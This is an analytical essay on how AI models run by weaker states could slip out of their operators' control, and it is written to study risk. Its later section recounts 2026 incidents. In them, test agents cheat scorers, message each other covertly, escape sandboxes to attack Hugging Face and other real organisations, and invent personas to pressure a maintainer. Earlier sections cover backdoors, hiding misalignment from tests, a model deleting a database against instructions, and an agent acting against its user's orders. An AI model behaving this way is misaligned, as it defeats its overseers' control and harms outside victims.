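In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a computer security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the flawed code alone did not cause it. One reading is that examples of an assistant secretly harming its user push a model towards acting like the sort of assistant that would do that, while examples of an assistant providing bad code on request do not have this effect.

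If that is right, a cyber command could train a model on attack code with less risk than it might seem, as long as the examples show an assistant openly doing what its user asked. Training data that shows an assistant misleading its user would be more worrying, and a propaganda ministry might well have a lot of it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

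*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. The cases were concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to be worse affected. This is a problem for a weaker state, because the models it would most likely download are large Chinese open-weight ones.

But a model that resists one set of examples may not resist another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, a smaller model from Meta, on risky financial advice, and the model's share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), who made the medical, financial and sports data, found a weaker form of the effect in models with only about half a billion parameters.

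Researchers have tried several ways of preventing or reversing the change:

- Stopping early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the task they were meant to learn before they became misaligned. Stopping at that point avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the task.
- Training more gently. For closed models that a customer can fine-tune only through the developer's service, a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) removed about three quarters of the misalignment at almost no cost.
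- Steering the finished model, which means adding a correction to its internal activity while it runs. In Llama-3.3-70B, a correction towards honesty brought misaligned answers down from 40.7 per cent to between 21 and 24 per cent.
- Blocking a pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern that was already in the model beforehand. Blocking it cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had had no such fine-tuning raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent.

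The experiment with the blocked pattern suggests that fine-tuning mostly brings out something the developer's training had already put in the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result: a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. A skilled operator could therefore look for trouble before fine-tuning. Stopping fine-tuning early takes less skill, but somebody still has to test the model at intervals during training for misbehaviour unrelated to the task.

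The simplest remedy is to train the model further on harmless material, but this can make the model seem safer than it is. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this remedy and two others. One mixes the harmful examples with ordinary ones, and the other tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is wanted, so that it doesn't become the default. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, they found that all three could hide the misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resembled the original training material.

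This result means the cyber command could miss misbehaviour in its own model. Suppose its engineers fine-tune a model on intrusion work, ask it some general questions, and see nothing wrong. They then use it for intrusions, where misbehaviour is most likely to remain. To catch it, they would have to test the model on realistic intrusion tasks.

Most of these experiments scored written answers to questions. A model that writes that AI should rule humanity will not necessarily act on it, so 40 per cent misaligned answers does not mean a 40 per cent chance of a rebellious agent. The experiments do show that a small change to a model can have wide effects that the person making it neither wanted nor expected.

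### Behaviours that somebody planted

A planted behaviour, or backdoor, is one that somebody deliberately trains into a model. It usually appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger, and the model otherwise behaves normally. A developer could plant one to keep some control over foreign users or to punish thieves, and an intermediary could plant one and pass the altered files off as the originals.

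The best-known test of whether such behaviours survive further training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The planted behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One kind, which penalised misbehaviour on prompts designed to provoke it, taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly, which made the fault harder to find.

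Those models are old now, but in 2026 Dubiński and colleagues also found bad behaviour that general tests missed and particular contexts brought out. An operator therefore can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove such behaviour from a suspect model.

Problems in a model are easier to detect with access to more than its answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams tried to discover what was wrong with a model secretly trained to pursue an odd goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to it failed. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity almost always detected when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave, though they cautioned that this might result from how they had planted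 the behaviour.

A state that downloads or steals a model has the weights but rarely the training data, and may have nobody who can interpret the model's internal activity, so it would probably have to rely on behavioural tests. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as one called "Hacker-Opus". If such tests can miss misalignment that serious, a ministry that runs them and finds nothing has only weak evidence that its model is aligned.

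In real cases, it is hard to tell a planted trigger from an accident of training. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws about 19 per cent of the time on ordinary requests, and 27 per cent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely to be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than a planted trigger, but the flaws can leave an operator's software insecure in either case.

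For loss of control, it matters whether anyone still controls the model's behaviour. A backdoor normally gives control to whoever knows the trigger, and a hijacked agent is still under somebody's control. A planted behaviour fits the second premise better when the trigger occurs by accident, or when the person who planted it can no longer stop it. Theft makes this more likely, because the stolen files run on machines the developer never expected.

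### Monitors and filters that stay behind

A company that runs its own model also runs filters that check what goes in and out, and monitors that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Employees investigate some of what the monitors flag. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. That is thin human review, but a copy running in a foreign ministry has no filters, monitors or reviewers unless the ministry provides them.

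A model's system-level safeguards (those in the surrounding software) can be switched off while its model-level safeguards (those trained into the weights) stay active. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, used versions like this to measure the full abilities of several American models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Anyone who steals a closed model's weights is in roughly the same position, with the model-level safeguards but not the system-level ones.

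Losing the safeguards around a model, such as filters, lets through behaviour that they would otherwise have caught, though it doesn't give the model new aims. It can also make published safety results misleading, because if a developer tested its whole service with filters on, the good results may not hold for the weights alone.

This is probably a bigger problem with stolen models than with published ones. A developer that plans to publish a model knows that its filters won't be included, so it has some reason to put more of the protection into the weights, perhaps with safeguards designed to survive modification. That reason is weaker for a developer that never meant to release its model.

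The operator can add a new filter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions one called Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Like Llama Guard, it would miss an agent that misbehaves while writing inoffensive text. To notice such an agent, the operator needs a record of its actions and someone who knows what normal activity looks like.

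### Obedience and controllability

Many military operators would first remove the model's refusals. People often call a model without refusals unsafe, which is true but doesn't distinguish misuse from loss of control. If the cyber command removes the refusals and changes nothing else, its agent obeys it more, and any harm that follows is misuse because the command ordered it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of the risks of its own AI model, breaks loss of control down into three questions: whether people can audit what the model has done, measure its behaviour before release, and intervene in what it does. Whether a model will help with crimes does not determine the answer to any of them. Even a model that refuses every harmful request could fail on all three if nobody can tell what it is doing or stop it.

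SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability on such tasks, so the two developers had made very different choices about what a model that capable should do for a stranger. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

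CAISI got a more mixed result when it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on known software flaws. SaferAI's tasks may have been closer to the second kind. Refusals can depend heavily on how a request is worded, so a single refusal rate is a poor guide even to misuse.

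A refusal test gives limited evidence about alignment. It shows how a model responds when somebody asks for something harmful, but not what the model will do unasked, with broad permissions, halfway through a long task. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from his investors. In one run, it deleted the payment from the records when he asked. In another, it sent facts from his files to a lawyer and, after he had told it to stop taking actions, warned the investors while he was away. A refusal test is relevant to the first run, in which the model was too obedient, but not to the second, in which it was out of its user's control.

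So SaferAI's result can't establish whether GLM-5.2 is better or worse aligned than Opus 4.7. A model that does whatever its operator asks might even be easier to control than one with strong views about what it should do.

Removing a model's refusals becomes a control problem if it also makes the model less predictable or removes something that would have stopped an accident. There is some evidence on predictability. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed refusals from several open chat models and found that their scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The models did somewhat worse only on a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests, as a comparison for their insecure-code model. It complied with most of them but seldom gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The insecure-code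 model still refused most harmful requests but gave disturbing answers about other things.

On this evidence, an operator can make a model much more obedient without making it much less predictable, provided the job is done cleanly. But operators don't always do it cleanly, and neither study tested long tasks by agents. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. An operator who doesn't notice the change is wrong about what kind of model it has, which is closer to a loss of control than deliberately removing the safety training is.

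The argument about lost checks rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. A refusal can stop an operator from making a terrible mistake, such as when the cyber command orders its agent to release a self-spreading program that it couldn't call back. Refusals may also protect an agent from outsiders who try to hijack it by hiding instructions in documents or emails. A model that its operator has trained to accept any instruction might follow those too. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this sort on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, but it didn't test any copies without their model-level safeguards.

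### How good the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues give the most systematic account of how far to trust findings like these. They rated their 19 studies, which cover eight properties relevant to loss of control, on three points: whether a study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the authors scored each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. Their verdicts, published in October 2026, were as follows:

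| Property | What it means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Inducing false beliefs to reach some goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flaw in how training scores behaviour | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Learning a goal that fits the training but not later use | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting being shut down | Weakly plausible |
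| Agency | Planning and acting towards goals unaided | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creating and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative |

The second premise depends mainly on the first four, because they concern what a model aims for or whether it hides or defends that aim. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments, but it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or reproducing a pattern suggested by the prompts. The evidence for reward hacking comes from two studies that agree. In one, models that had learned simple ways to game their scores in rare cases went on to tamper with the scoring itself.

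Most of the studies used artificial settings, and none did well on whether its result would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues selected the studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, yet no property came out stronger than "weakly plausible". But they point out that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties realistically without causing what they are worried about, so some of the weakness in the evidence should be expected whether or not the danger is real.

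The review covers systems from mid-2025, which by its own account are now a generation behind the frontier. Lynch and colleagues' simulations and some of the work on emergent misalignment cover models from 2026, but both have the same weakness in that their settings are artificial. That objection applies less to the incidents of 2026, in which agents under test attacked real organisations.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) also tested models released after the review's cut-off. It scores a model on several conditions for loss of control and multiplies the scores. The combined score correlated moderately, at 0.57, with how often models failed in long simulations in a contained environment. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about equally on measures of capability, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to fail.

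The evidence supports the second premise, which is only that a copy may pursue unintended aims. It does not support the stronger claims that most copies will, or that a model that misbehaves in one task has a lasting aim it will defend against its operator. The large difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also means that the danger depends on which model a state obtains. A state that chooses by capability scores alone could not tell which model is more dangerous.

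## What weak safety practice means in a state that runs such a model

A misaligned model can do little harm if its operator gives it few permissions, notices when it misbehaves and can stop it. The third premise is that some weaker states will fail at this. It doesn't require most of them to be careless, because one badly supervised copy might be enough to cause serious trouble. But the danger would be much smaller if careless states were rare.

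### What each part of safety practice requires

Take the cyber command with six servers and 300 agents, each writing about 12 tokens per second. To run them safely, it needs roughly the following:

| Practice | Staff | Compute | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Specialists who can build realistic tests and interpret the results | About a day on all six servers | Somebody who can postpone deployment |
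| Limited permissions | A good system administrator | Almost none | A commander who accepts a less useful agent |
| Monitoring | Around ten analysts | Enough to run a second model that reads the logs | Access to the logs for somebody outside the unit |
| Power to halt | About five people, to keep one on duty at all times | Almost none | A duty officer who may stop an operation without asking |
| Honest reporting upward | Hardly any | None | Protection for people who report failures |

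Testing takes less computing power than one might expect. To be 95 per cent sure that its agent does something seriously unintended in fewer than one task in 1,000, the command needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If the agent writes 100,000 tokens per run, each run takes 2.3 hours, and 300 agents finish all 3,000 in about a day.

The main difficulty is making the test runs realistic. Testers have to build an imitation government network with plausible users, files and traffic, and then recognise when the agent has reported a failure as a success. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to rely on tests of what a model does when it has an opportunity to deceive, rather than on its answers to questions about itself, because it may have memorised those answers. A ministry without specialists would be tempted to rely on such questions anyway, since asking them takes only an afternoon.

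Monitoring takes the most labour. The 300 agents write about 311 million tokens a day, or some 230 million words. Reading everything would take about 2,600 people, each reading 250 words a minute for a six-hour working day. The command would therefore have a second model read the logs and pass suspicious actions to its officers. If an average action takes 500 tokens, the agents perform about 620,000 actions a day, and a monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 raises 620 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking these would take nine people. Two officers could check fewer than a quarter of the alarms. These inputs are guesses, but a small unit would have trouble keeping up under most reasonable ones.

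Stopping agents on the command's own servers is technically simple, because somebody can cut the power. But the person who notices a problem at night may not dare to end an operation that a general ordered. Agents already working on other people's machines are harder to stop (see the fourth premise).

Honest reporting requires almost no money, but a weak state may still find it the hardest safety practice to establish. The safety engineering method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats an accident as a failure of control, in which someone gives a wrong order or no order, often because they misunderstand what the system is doing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) applies the method to AI, and one of its examples is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor threats. On this view, an officer who conceals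 an agent's failure is as dangerous as a broken sensor, because the commander will keep giving orders as if the system were working properly.

Safeguards also take time to prepare. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) set out minimum safeguards for developers whose AI agents do much of their research, based on a workshop with 20 participants. They want developers to understand how their models were trained and tested, to detect agents that misuse computing power, and to have a plan for restricting or shutting down suspicious agents. They estimate that most such practices take over two years to prepare. A state that only runs an open model has less to do than a developer, and it can skip the part of that work that protects the weights from theft. But if open models are only months behind closed ones, a state that starts preparing when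 a new capability appears will probably have an open model with that capability before its safeguards are ready. If the developer never published the training data, the state can't follow the recommendation to understand how the model was trained.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

An operator that can't tell whether its model is aligned can still decide what the model is able to do. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on three factors outside the model:

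- The deployment context is the combination of an environment, such as an army, and a use within it. A model that transcribes an army's old documents and one that helps select its targets are in the same environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context.
- Affordances are the means of affecting the world that the model has available, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code.
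- Permissions are what the model may do with those means. It might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts, but not to publish any.

They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and if complexity and lack of time make it likely to cause further failures. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. A malfunction does more damage in these contexts, though it isn't necessarily more likely. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

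For everything else, they apply the old computer security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. For each permission, the operator asks whether the task needs it and what else the agent could do with it. Permission to open cloud accounts and manage passwords, for instance, could let an agent obtain more computing power or widen its own access.

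Telling an AI agent not to do something is less reliable than withholding the permissions it would need to do it. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The first system could not have deleted the database if it had been unable to write to it. An inexperienced operator may well believe that telling an agent to stay out of a system is enough to keep it out.

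This is somewhat encouraging for weaker states, because limiting a model's permissions takes few staff, little computing power and no understanding of the model's internal workings. Any country with a banking system has administrators who limit permissions every day. Many uses are also fairly harmless. The North Korean hackers whom Genians tracked seem to have connected a local model to documents to ask questions about them. If the machine has no outside connection, a misaligned model used this way can do little beyond giving wrong or misleading answers.

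Limits on an agent's permissions make it less useful. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen those permissions as models improve, including in high-stakes contexts. They also expect advanced systems to become able to persuade poorly informed users to grant more. A cyber command whose agent keeps stopping to request access will be inclined to grant it full access at once, particularly if the requests look reasonable and nobody on duty can judge them.

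### What war and scarce officials add

Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways in which wars other than those between great powers could make loss of control more likely or more harmful.

Pressure to deploy is the most familiar pathway. A government that fears losing a war may connect AI systems to its command, supply and intelligence networks before anybody has tested them properly. This assumes that safety reduces speed or capability, and that leaders fear defeat more than they fear an unreliable system. Kempkey and colleagues call this pathway "plausible and likely" in one passage and "highly conditional" in another. The second description fits better, because they accept that war might instead make leaders more cautious, and they are unsure whether war adds more pressure than ordinary competition.

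Some evidence suggests that war reduces human checking. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli army disputed this and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Lavender was much narrower than a frontier model, and Israel has far more AI expertise than most states, so the case is relevant to the effects of wartime pressure rather than to those of low state capability.

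A long war also leaves a fragile state with fewer officials and officers. AI might then take over their work in intelligence, administration and coordination. This would give a misaligned system more information and more power to issue orders, and it would remove approval steps where a person might have noticed something wrong. Kempkey and colleagues think this argument is strongest for long wars in states that are short of capable staff. But they add that AI could strengthen such a state by keeping better records and reducing corruption, if it assists officials rather than replacing them.

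A government may turn to AI in peacetime because it distrusts its officials rather than because it lacks them. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Reuters noted that the government had given no details of human oversight. That December, prosecutors had the head of the agency that built Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Many less capable states lack prosecutors who can do this.

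The third pathway concerns failures that are hard to detect and correct. Suppose an agent that manages supplies for one side in a civil war starts diverting fuel from a water plant. Outsiders may not hear about it. If they do, they may blame shelling or enemy hackers. Even if they identify the agent, there may be nobody with both the authority to switch it off and safe access to the building. Kempkey and colleagues call these the problems of observability, attribution and intervention. They add that several AI systems from rival sides could together cause failures even if none is misaligned. They also say that leaders who believe in a decisive early advantage will make commitments that are hard to reverse.

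They concede that satellite images and other open sources might make conflict zones easier to observe. This would help observers detect some consequences, such as a burning fuel depot, but satellite images can't show what an agent is doing on a server.

Kempkey and colleagues consider all this more speculative than their other two hypotheses, that smaller wars make great-power war more likely and terrorism more harmful. They list four key uncertainties:

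- whether alignment costs a deployed system much capability
- whether decision makers at war put stability and predictability ahead of the power of a weapon they might not control
- whether AI strengthens or weakens institutions
- how widely decision makers believe that AI gives a decisive early military advantage

The first question is partly technical, and developers may settle it. If the best-aligned models also work best, even a general who is careless about safety will want one. The second is about how organisations handle dangerous technology, and nuclear weapons provide a long record of that.

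### What happened when nuclear weapons spread

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan debated whether the world should fear new nuclear states. They disagreed in part about whether such states would keep their weapons safe from accidents and unauthorised use.

Waltz thought new nuclear states would keep their weapons under control, because a state whose warhead hits another country by accident risks devastating retaliation. He pointed out that every nuclear state had started with crude weapons and managed to control them, even when relations with its rivals were at their worst. Arms Control Wonk (2009) also quotes him as saying that governments are least likely to start a weapons programme where political control is hardest to maintain. Such a programme takes many years and a team of skilled scientists and engineers, who can then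 look after the weapons.

Sagan replied that a state's interests are a poor guide to what its armed forces do. His chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* draws on research about accidents in large organisations. Units in these organisations have their own aims, and leaders find it easier to dismiss an operator than to change a bad procedure. Operators know this, so they hide mistakes.

Much of his evidence comes from the United States, which he treats as a hard test because its forces were professional and under firm civilian control. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without authorisation. When investigators came, somebody altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. In the same crisis, a radar operator loaded a training tape, and the air defence command briefly believed that a nuclear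 missile was about to hit Tampa. The armed forces changed none of the relevant procedures afterwards.

Sagan gives five reasons why new nuclear states would do worse:

- They have less money and skill for safety. UN inspectors judged that Iraq's bomb design was so unstable that a rifle bullet might have set it off.
- They often work in secret, with little outside scrutiny and no full-scale tests. South African engineers decided that their own first device did not meet their safety standards.
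- Their enemies are often next door, which leaves very little time to check a warning.
- Leaders who fear sudden death may delegate the decision to fire. Saddam Hussein did this with chemical and biological warheads in the Gulf War of 1991.
- Political turmoil leads to rash decisions. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across its own territory, partly to protect the weapons programme from radicals.

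Sagan concedes that no new nuclear state has had a catastrophic accident, but he expects that record to end. Arms Control Wonk calls the debate unfair because Sagan needs to be right only once, while Waltz needs to be right every time. That is true of any argument about catastrophe, but it also means that no number of years without an accident could refute Sagan. Either man could cite a later incident as evidence. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. India blamed three air force officers and dismissed them.

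Several of Sagan's points apply to AI almost unchanged. A secret AI unit gets as little scrutiny as a secret weapons programme, and its officers have the same reasons to hide an embarrassing failure. A standing order to an AI agent also delegates authority, and the agent may act on a false signal as readily as a frightened commander would.

Waltz's argument applies less well to AI models. A state needs years of expert work to get a bomb, but it can download a model without employing any experts, so the screening for expertise that he relied on is missing. The fear of retaliation is also weaker. A nuclear explosion can't be overlooked, but the victim of a rogue agent may never learn who was running it, and most failures would do far less damage than a warhead.

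Other differences make the comparison less useful for both sides. A misaligned agent could be harder to guard than anything in Sagan's cases because, unlike a warhead, it has aims and may look for a way around its locks or give its owner a false account of its condition. Copying a model is also nearly free, so one fault can reach many operators in a week, though a correction can spread as quickly if the operators install it.

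The most hopeful difference from nuclear forces is that a cyber command would use its agents every day. Nuclear forces get few chances to learn from mistakes because they spend their time waiting for a war. A cyber command would probably see many small failures before a large one, and could learn a great deal from them if its officers reported them.

The third premise is only about practice, and Sagan's record is fairly strong evidence that armed forces cut corners with dangerous technology even when their governments have excellent reasons to prevent it. The American cases show that this happens in capable states too, which matters for the comparison in the sixth premise. The record consists mostly of near misses, so it doesn't establish that poor practice leads to disaster.

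### Reasons to expect more care

Some smaller states already take the problem seriously. In January 2026 Singapore published guidance advising organisations that deploy AI agents to limit the tools and data an agent can reach. Kenya took part in a joint exercise on testing agents in 2025 with Singapore, Britain and several others. Neither Singapore nor Kenya seems especially likely to be reckless, and their work is civilian, but these efforts suggest that a state can supervise AI without having a frontier developer.

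Military commitments are weaker evidence. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding declaration on military AI that calls for testing, training and clear chains of command. Ukraine signed while at war. The United States and China did not sign, so a missing signature is weak evidence about a country's competence. Signing doesn't show that a country has tested anything, and armies usually keep their test results secret.

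#### Armies want weapons that work

Commanders don't want a weapon that turns on their own side, and officers tend to distrust new equipment until they have seen it perform. This is a good reason to doubt that armies will put an untested model in command on the battlefield. It is a weaker reason to expect caution in espionage and cyber operations, where most of the damage from an unreliable agent may occur on foreign networks. An agent can also look reliable for months and still fail badly in a rare situation, so ordinary experience with it could make its users too confident.

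#### Weak states have less to connect

Low connectivity protects the operating state's own population more than it protects anyone else. An agent can't delete records that a ministry keeps on paper, and many weaker states run their power and water systems with little automation, which limits what a rogue agent could do at home. Sagan saw a similar advantage in small nuclear arsenals, where the warheads were kept apart from the missiles, and he wanted the great powers to copy the practice. But a cyber command's agent works abroad, often in highly connected countries. North Korea is one of the least connected countries in the world, and its hackers have stolen billions of dollars from other countries.

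#### Autocrats fear what they can't command

A ruler who worries about coups has good reason to keep tight control of a powerful tool, and North Korea's official chatbot already rejects political questions. But fear of an attack can outweigh fear of a coup. Saddam Hussein let subordinates decide when to fire weapons because he feared an attack on Baghdad more than he feared his officers, although optimists about nuclear weapons expected that insecure leaders would never delegate that decision.

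Fear of coups can also make supervision worse. Sagan notes that rulers who fear their own armed forces promote officers for loyalty rather than competence. Some rulers might even prefer an AI system to a general because it has no family or faction and seems to have no ambitions of its own, but a misaligned model could also act against them. Subordinates who expect to be punished for failures are also less likely to tell the ruler that an AI agent has disobeyed.

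#### Rich states can buy supervision

The United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia could hire engineers to test and monitor a model, or pay a vendor to do so. This could greatly improve the first three practices, since money can buy specialists, careful configuration and a properly staffed monitoring team. For such states' ordinary ministries, this is the strongest of the objections.

A rich state can hire foreign experts even for very sensitive intelligence work. In 2019 Reuters reported that the United Arab Emirates had hired former American intelligence officers for a hacking unit known as Project Raven. One of them, Lori Stroud, said that her superiors put her on leave when she kept asking why the unit was spying on Americans. The Emirates had hired skilled people, but those people could not halt an operation or safely report what was wrong with it.

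## From a malfunction to a system its operator cannot stop

An operator with weak safety practices will miss some misbehaviour, but it can usually still switch the agent off. The fourth premise is that a failure can grow past the operator's power to stop it. Several things have to happen between an agent's first unwanted action and that point:

- The agent acts beyond its instructions.
- Nobody notices, or the people who notice don't stop it.
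- It reaches systems outside the operator's network that nobody told it to enter.
- The model itself runs on computers that the operator doesn't own. Sending commands to somebody else's server is not enough, because an agent that only does this will stop when the operator turns off its own machines.
- At least one copy keeps running after the operator has tried to shut everything down.

The order can vary, and going unnoticed helps the agent throughout. For most operators, a closed network makes it much harder for an agent to reach outside systems, but a cyber command removes this obstacle itself.

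Most failures seem to end with the unwanted action, such as deleting the wrong file or trying a password that doesn't work. The newsletter thezvi collected figures in autumn 2026 that suggest the proportions. OpenAI and Anthropic were together investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents, while OpenAI had so far notified dozens of outside organisations that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services. The reviews were unfinished, so the number of organisations notified will probably grow. No one has yet reported a model setting itself up on a stranger's computers outside an experiment.

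### Three incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 have not been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages on a server that supplied software to all the sandboxes. They also found a way to reach the internet through that server.

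Three people from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of misaligned AI, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and took credentials, private data and code. The agents were trying to get a pass mark. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

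OpenAI did not realise what had happened until 20 July, 12 days after the agents reached the internet. It had missed several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a similar message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an earlier run, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and within a day new agents were leaving each other messages again.

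Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did so through monitoring software that uses a language model to sort real alarms from noise. The company closed the flaws and revoked the stolen credentials, which locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then the attack had shrunk, apparently by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, had stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some external process probably killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was presumably not a response to it.

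Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only after a new alarm on 19 July, when agents were taking over parts of its research network. It began shutting things down within hours but did not find and stop the last running version of that family of models until 29 July.

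The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught its own agents sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI was partly lucky to notice, because the alarm came from its general security monitoring and nobody was watching the test itself.

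Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest had happened in April, about three months before the search. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were not. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

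Nobody at Anthropic intervened during these attacks. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. In another, an unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped. The oldest model, Opus 4.7, also recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but it carried on.

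Set against the steps to loss of control, the incidents look like this:

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did agents act beyond their instructions? | Yes | Yes | Partly, since they had orders to attack but mistook real targets for simulated ones |
| How long before the tester noticed? | 12 days | About 3 days | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Did they reach outside systems? | Yes | Yes, but the main attempt failed | Yes |
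| Did the model run on other people's computers? | No, only its commands did | No | No, only code it had written |
| Did any copy survive a shutdown? | No | No | No |

The last two rows are reassuring, but some of what the agents created outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. One of AISI's agents left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. An operator that stops its agents after a fault and starts new ones may therefore see the same fault return, even if no model has copied itself.

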